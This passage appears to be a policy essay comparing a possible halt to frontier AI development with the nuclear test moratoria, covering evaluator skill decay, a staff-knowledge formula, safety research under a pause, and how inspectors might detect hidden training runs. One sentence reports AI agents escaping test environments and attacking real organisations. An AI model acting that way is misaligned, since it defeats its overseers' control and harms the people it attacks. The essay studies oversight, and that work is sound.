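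Companies might change it too. Barnett notes that training after pretraining has generally taken much less computation than pretraining, though the amount is growing. Governments would have to decide whether further training of an old model counted as a new run, and whether to include the computation used to train the original. If they counted only the extra training, a developer could keep improving a model that would be far too large to train legally from scratch. A strict rule would prevent this, but might also keep companies from fixing a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people were using.

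Gan's model separates the danger of using an existing AI system from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause removes the danger from training, but the danger from use falls only as safety research continues. AI overseers would therefore have systems in use to study throughout a halt, and unlike warhead designers, they could still test the complete system.

### The closest to a fixed technology

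A compute cap with research restrictions would come closest to giving AI overseers a fixed subject. If the restrictions cut research effort to a tenth, and progress slowed in proportion, developers would take ten years to make the improvements in methods they now make in one. Evaluators' knowledge of what the best models can do, which now stays current for months, might then stay current for years. It would stay current even longer if the agreement limited the supply of chips and strictly controlled further training of old models.

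A ceiling on overall capability could freeze the best model's abilities more directly, but only if evaluators could measure those abilities reliably even when companies had a reason to hide them. Perplexity is not a suitable measure, and nobody has yet agreed on another. A compute cap alone would do the least to freeze abilities. If set well below the frontier, it might give evaluators a few years before models permitted under the cap surpassed the ones they knew.

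Even under the most complete halt, only some AI overseers would work on a technology that stood still. Those who study the frozen models could build up decades of experience with them, much as warhead designers have with old test results, but anyone looking for secret projects would have to keep up with growing stocks of chips and whatever methods their opponents had invented.

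## Whether a halted AI field would keep its custodians

A halt to frontier AI would come while evaluators were still inventing their methods. The 1992 moratorium on nuclear testing came when weapons design was a much older field. The United States had also stopped testing from 1958 to 1961, when weapons design was at an early stage similar to that of AI evaluation.

### The first moratorium

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October while diplomats negotiated a ban. The suspension lasted almost three years. The most detailed insider account is William Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). Ogle had led the test division at Los Alamos and interviewed at least 72 people for the book. Four colleagues finished it after his death and added an epilogue arguing that the United States could not safely give up testing,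 so they were not neutral about the moratorium's effects.

When testing stopped, the laboratories still disagreed about how to test. Livermore had exploded a small device underground in September 1957 and wanted to move most of its tests there. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, doubted that anyone could measure an underground explosion well enough. The laboratories did little to resolve the question during the moratorium, and they had trouble with underground testing for some time after tests resumed.

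Bradbury half welcomed a pause in testing. In January 1958 he complained that Los Alamos was making little progress for its money, and he thought a moratorium would force it to take stock. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratories, expected the results of two recent test series to keep them usefully busy for eighteen months or two years. But Bradbury warned that if the moratorium lasted more than a couple of years, it was not obvious what Los Alamos would be for.

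At first, test staff moved to other work. In mid-1959 Bradbury planned to move about a tenth of his test staff to other programmes within a year. Time's *The Atom* describes specialists learning what they could from old data, developing theories they could not confirm and gradually moving into other fields. Frank Shelton, who had been technical director of the Pentagon's nuclear weapons project, left to study weapon effects for an aircraft company. He came back as a contractor in 1961, according to his *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer* (1992).

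The laboratories then turned to related projects. Los Alamos worked on a nuclear rocket, and Livermore on a nuclear engine for missiles and on using explosions to dig harbours. Both also studied how to detect other countries' tests, which required many of the same instruments and skills as testing. By the end of 1960 some of this work employed more people than before the moratorium. Ogle's colleagues thought the country was better prepared to test underground in late 1961 than it would have been a year earlier, so its readiness had fallen and then partly recovered.

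The Pacific test site did not recover. Officials assumed that public fear of fallout would rule out atmospheric tests even if testing resumed, so they saw little reason to pay for the site. In August 1959 they disbanded the scientific group that had run overseas tests for more than ten years. Ogle considered this possibly the most serious mistake of the moratorium. The Army had 1,000 people at Eniwetok Atoll at the end of 1958 and 20 a year later.

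### How the laboratories returned to testing

Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that pressure to test was growing in both countries. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Starting on 1 September, it carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. Soviet scientists had evidently prepared carefully while their diplomats negotiated.

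The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, but resumed Pacific tests only in 1962. Ogle's colleagues blame the difference on staffing. People who could run underground tests had kept working on related projects, while nobody had kept the Pacific team together. They admit that the underground team's readiness was luck, since no one had chosen those projects to stay ready. Politics also delayed the Pacific tests, because atmospheric tests were more controversial and Kennedy was slower to approve them.

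The laboratories later said that the designers themselves had lost skill during the first moratorium. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) warned that expert judgment might fade in as little as three to five years without tests, "as we found" in that moratorium. But the moratorium lasted less than three years, so it could not have shown what happens after five. All three worked at Livermore and were arguing against new limits on testing. The lead author, George Miller, is the former director who now thinks the warheads do not need tests.

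There is better evidence that designers became overconfident. They kept designing weapons throughout the moratorium, and Time reported that by the end the laboratories had about 30 that scientists were anxious to test fully. Robert Thorn, a deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that the laboratory had certified some weapons without testing them because it trusted its codes. When it later tested them, some worked and others did not. Thorn also wanted testing to continue, but he was admitting his own laboratory's mistakes.

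Critics instead concluded from the same failures that the laboratories should not have put poorly tested weapons into service. On that view, a pause does less harm if nobody relies on new designs until it ends.

### What the 1963 promises were worth

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, remembering 1961, insisted on four safeguards, which the Kennedy administration promised to provide:

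- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- strong weapons laboratories
- the ability to resume the banned kinds of test promptly
- better means of monitoring other countries

The first two safeguards survived largely intact into the 1980s because designers needed underground tests and laboratories for their ordinary work, but the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests did not. At first, the Air Force kept a special wing of aircraft for such tests, and laboratory staff took part in realistic exercises. As a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, even the programme's strongest supporters turned to more urgent matters. The programme ended in 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. Ten years later, almost nobody who knew how to run such tests was left.

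President Clinton made similar promises in 1997 when he sought the Senate's approval for a complete test ban, including a promise to keep the basic ability to resume underground tests. Staff at the Nevada test site held exercises and kept a list of retired experts to call on. Even so, John Hopkins, a former associate director of Los Alamos cited by Ritchie, concluded in 2016 that the country would have to reinvent testing rather than simply resume it. An underground test requires some fifteen specialties to work together, from drilling to nuclear chemistry. In *America's Nuclear Test Readiness Posture*, Steeves is unsure whether the United States could resume testing at all.

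A government that halted AI development might also promise to keep a team of evaluators ready for the end of the halt. The history of similar nuclear promises suggests that such a team would last much longer if it had regular work than if it only held exercises.

### How an AI halt would differ

If AI development halted, evaluators could still run their central experiment, which is testing the model itself. Nuclear weapons designers lost theirs when nuclear testing ended. Those tests had supplied their data, trained newcomers and shown whose judgment deserved trust. AI evaluators could run a frozen model thousands of times, change one setting and run it again, or study its internal workings. A newcomer could predict what a model would do and test that prediction the same afternoon.

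If the field halted, stronger models would stop arriving regularly and showing evaluators where their methods fail. After ten years with the same few models, evaluators might know them far better than anyone knows a model today, but they might also assume that a stronger model would fail in the same ways. They would have no way to check, just as a designer in 1960 could not test a new warhead that existed only on paper.

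A halted AI field would have many more people to draw on than nuclear weapons design did. The United States had fewer than a hundred experienced weapons designers when testing stopped. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI research. The figure would be thousands if it included only technical staff at the leading companies, and tens of millions if it included every software engineer. Most of these people build AI and have never overseen it. The British institute's technical staff is not much larger than the group of American weapons designers was. But if the institute lost an evaluator in the first years of a halt, it could look for a replacement among thousands of people who had recently worked on frontier models.

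Many of those people would have to change jobs, because the agreement that Scher studies would make much of their research illegal. They could run existing models for customers, write other software or move into fields such as medicine and finance. A weapons designer's most specialised skills have few other uses, which helped the laboratories keep people. AI evaluators could leave more easily, and the best would probably have the most offers. But an evaluator who kept working with AI elsewhere would stay partly in practice and could return later, as Shelton did.

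Much more of the knowledge in AI is also public. Weapons designers learned from secret documents and from each other, while AI researchers publish papers, code and open-weight models. Newcomers can also use AI models to learn some methods after the people who invented them have retired. The models can't replace everything an experienced evaluator knows, and a new evaluator would have to be careful about learning her job from the systems she was supposed to check.

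Funding might be a greater weakness for a halted AI field. At the May 1993 meeting about the future of testing, one of the laboratory directors finally said that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received the same resources as before. Gusterson writes in his Institute for Advanced Study essay that stockpile stewardship began at $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion. The government could make that bargain because it both stopped the tests and paid the laboratories. Private companies employ most frontier AI experts. After a halt, these companies would still have customers to protect, but they would have less reason to pay for research into the dangers of models they could no longer build, so governments would have to pay for more of it.

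The first moratorium is the closer precedent for the early years of an AI halt. It interrupted people who had not settled on their methods and who expected it to be short, while a rival was preparing to end it. If an AI halt lasted for decades, the period since 1992 would become more relevant, because overseers would have to train people who had never seen a new frontier model.

### What the formula predicts

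The earlier formula can show how these changes might combine. As before, it is an illustration with assumed numbers:

**K = (l + a·k0) / (l + d + a)**

Here K is the share of the needed knowledge that staff hold, l the learning rate, d the obsolescence rate, a the departure rate and k0 the share that recruits already have.

The earlier case of a fast-changing subject and well-informed recruits represents the field before a halt, with l = 0.3, d = 0.5, a = 0.15 and k0 = 0.8. This gives K = (0.3 + 0.15 × 0.8) / (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.15) = 0.42/0.95 ≈ 0.44.

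When the halt begins, much less of their knowledge goes out of date. Some still would, because people would find new uses for old models and some research would continue, so let d fall to 0.1. With nothing else changed yet, K becomes 0.42/0.55, or 0.76.

Later the supply of trained recruits runs out, because people who worked on the last new models grow older or forget what they knew, and no company is training replacements. If recruits arrive knowing nothing useful, k0 is zero and K is 0.3/0.55, or 0.55, which is still higher than before the halt.

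Learning might also slow as experienced colleagues retire and the work attracts fewer ambitious people. If l halves to 0.15, K falls to 0.15/0.40, or 0.38. The overseers would then know less of their job than they did when models changed every few months.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the institution persuaded more of its staff to stay.

| Stage | K when 15% leave each year | K when 5% leave each year |
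|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Just after it begins | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| No trained recruits | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| No trained recruits, and learning halves | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Keeping more people slightly lowers K before the halt but becomes very valuable once well-informed recruits are no longer available. An AI institute that had relied on short contracts would have to start retaining staff as a weapons laboratory does, and it would need to change its contracts while the last well-trained people were still looking for jobs.

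The fall would be easy to miss because K would rise first. With these numbers, it would go from 0.44 to about 0.62 after one year of the halt and 0.73 after three. If trained recruits then disappeared and learning halved, K would be below its starting point after another four years. The first moratorium ended before such a pattern could have appeared.

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic. A recruit who had practised on open-weight models would already know something about the job. If k0 fell to 0.4 instead of zero and learning did not slow, K would be 0.65. Weapons designers take about as long to train now as they did before 1992, although they lost much more of their practical work than AI evaluators would, so the learning rate need not halve if experienced people stay to teach.

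### Would safety research get better or worse?

A halt is supposed to give researchers time to make AI safe, so their skill matters as much as the evaluators'. Some opponents of a pause argued in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model, that it would make safety research worse. Researchers improve their methods by testing them on a model and correcting what goes wrong. If they can use only older models, they may solve problems that no longer matter and miss the ones that stronger models will have.

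These opponents pointed to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study. Much of the researchers' theory turned out to have little to do with the systems companies later built. The opponents expected that plausible but mistaken ideas would again become accepted during a pause because nobody could test them. They also thought safety research was too closely tied to making AI more capable for governments to ban capability work without harming safety research, and that requiring officials to approve each project would slow even permitted work.

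A pause would leave researchers with plenty of models to study, which weakens the comparison with the years before 2020. Those models now include agents that have escaped from test environments and attacked real organisations, so researchers would still have many unsolved problems to work on. A fix for that behaviour would be useful even if a stronger model later needed a different one.

The case for a pause is that researchers have too little time with each model. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, would give them five years. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, then pause from 2035 to 2040. Both countries declare their computing power and make their research transparent, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

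Plan A partly answers the complaint about weak models because it would pause development only when AI had reached the level of the best human experts. Researchers would then have very capable models to study and to help them, but people would have to live with those models for five years and trust them with some of the research. The agreement that Scher studies would halt development sooner, which is safer in that respect but would leave researchers with models less like the systems they are preparing for.

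In Gan's model, how much a pause reduces risk depends heavily on whether research stays productive. In his example, a year of safety research at the normal pace cuts the monthly risk of catastrophe, at any given level of capability, to 36% of what it was. Five such years would cut it to less than 1% of its starting level. If research on frozen models were half as productive, five years would cut the risk to about 8% of that level, and if research were a tenth as productive, to about 60%.

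Gan allows that safety research may depend on how capable the models are, but his example assumes that it is equally productive at every level of capability, which is the assumption the opponents dispute. He also chose the rate of learning, rather than measuring it, to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. His model therefore explains what the two sides disagree about but can't settle which is right.

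The nuclear record gives each side some support. After 1992, designers learned a great deal from old tests, including why their codes had seemed to violate conservation of energy. During the first moratorium, designers who trusted their codes with untested weapons were sometimes wrong. AI researchers could likewise check claims about the models they had, but they could only guess whether their methods would work on a much stronger one. A gradual restart, with time to test those guesses on each new model, would reduce the danger of acting on a wrong guess.

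### When forgetting helps, and when it hurts

If everyone forgot how to build frontier AI, a secret project would be harder to carry out, which some people would welcome. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that lost skills might one day make nuclear weapons harder to rebuild, and the same could apply to any forbidden technology. But a secret project might also be easier to hide, because inspectors need some of those skills to recognise a violation.

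In his work on irreversible disarmament, Ritchie distinguishes weak decline, in which people stop using a technology but could easily start again, from strong decline, in which both the materials and the people who knew how to use them are gone. No disarmament is completely irreversible, but strong decline makes a return slow and expensive. Ritchie finds the poor state of American test readiness encouraging because it suggests that a disarmed country could not keep a weapons programme on standby for long.

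A halted AI field would have trouble getting beyond weak decline. Governments can't recall every published paper or every copy of an open model, and their agreement might leave existing data centres running. The skill most likely to fade is training very large models on thousands of chips, which nobody could legally practise. Even that loss would offer little protection if AI systems could do AI research, because they can be copied and their abilities don't fade when people's do. Scher therefore suggests that governments stop such systems from spreading.

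Inspectors could lose their skill before the technology became hard to rebuild. They would need experience of AI research to notice an unfamiliar training method in a company's code, or to judge whether an improvement in its models had an innocent explanation. Other checks need less of this experience. Scher's list of 28 includes rewards for whistleblowers, searches of financial records and surveillance of people hiring researchers. An American whistleblower scheme for financial crime, which he offers as a model, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee who reports a secret project already knows what it does, so inspectors don't have to work it out from the code.

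The first moratorium shows that inspecting and cheating can require closely related skills. In early 1959 the physicist Albert Latter worked out that a country could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the device in a huge underground cavity, which in theory would make the shock reaching distant instruments about 300 times weaker. Ogle writes that Edward Teller, the director of Livermore, had apparently suggested the idea, and that it confused the guidance for American negotiators, probably on purpose. Inspectors could not guard against this method until somebody had thought of it, and officials soon looked into testing the theory with chemical explosives in salt mines. An AI inspectorate would similarly need people who could invent ways to hide a training run.

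Those people could also help their own government break the agreement. In May 1961 Bradbury suggested using research on detecting tests as a "convenient umbrella" for getting test holes and equipment ready. Officials soon charged some of this work to the detection programme. One general warned that the preparations, if they became public, might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith. A rival could have the same suspicion about a large corps of AI inspectors who all knew how to build frontier models.

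An international inspectorate would reduce that suspicion, since experts from rival countries would work together and could watch one another. It could also employ researchers who might otherwise be tempted to join a secret project. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped set up science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian work. Ritchie describes the centres as part of a wider effort to manage the end of the Soviet weapons complex. He notes that efforts aimed directly at eliminating weapons and nuclear material did better than some others, so jobs alone may not be enough.

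Inspectors would need practice as well as jobs. In exercises, one team could hide a forbidden method in research code and another could look for it. Inspectors might also need to do some research themselves to learn what it looks like. In 1978, while negotiating a test ban, the Carter administration decided that any ban must be temporary and allow very small nuclear explosions, partly to maintain designers' skills. An AI agreement could similarly license a few small training experiments under joint supervision. More realistic experiments would train inspectors better but would also be closer to the research that the agreement was meant to stop.
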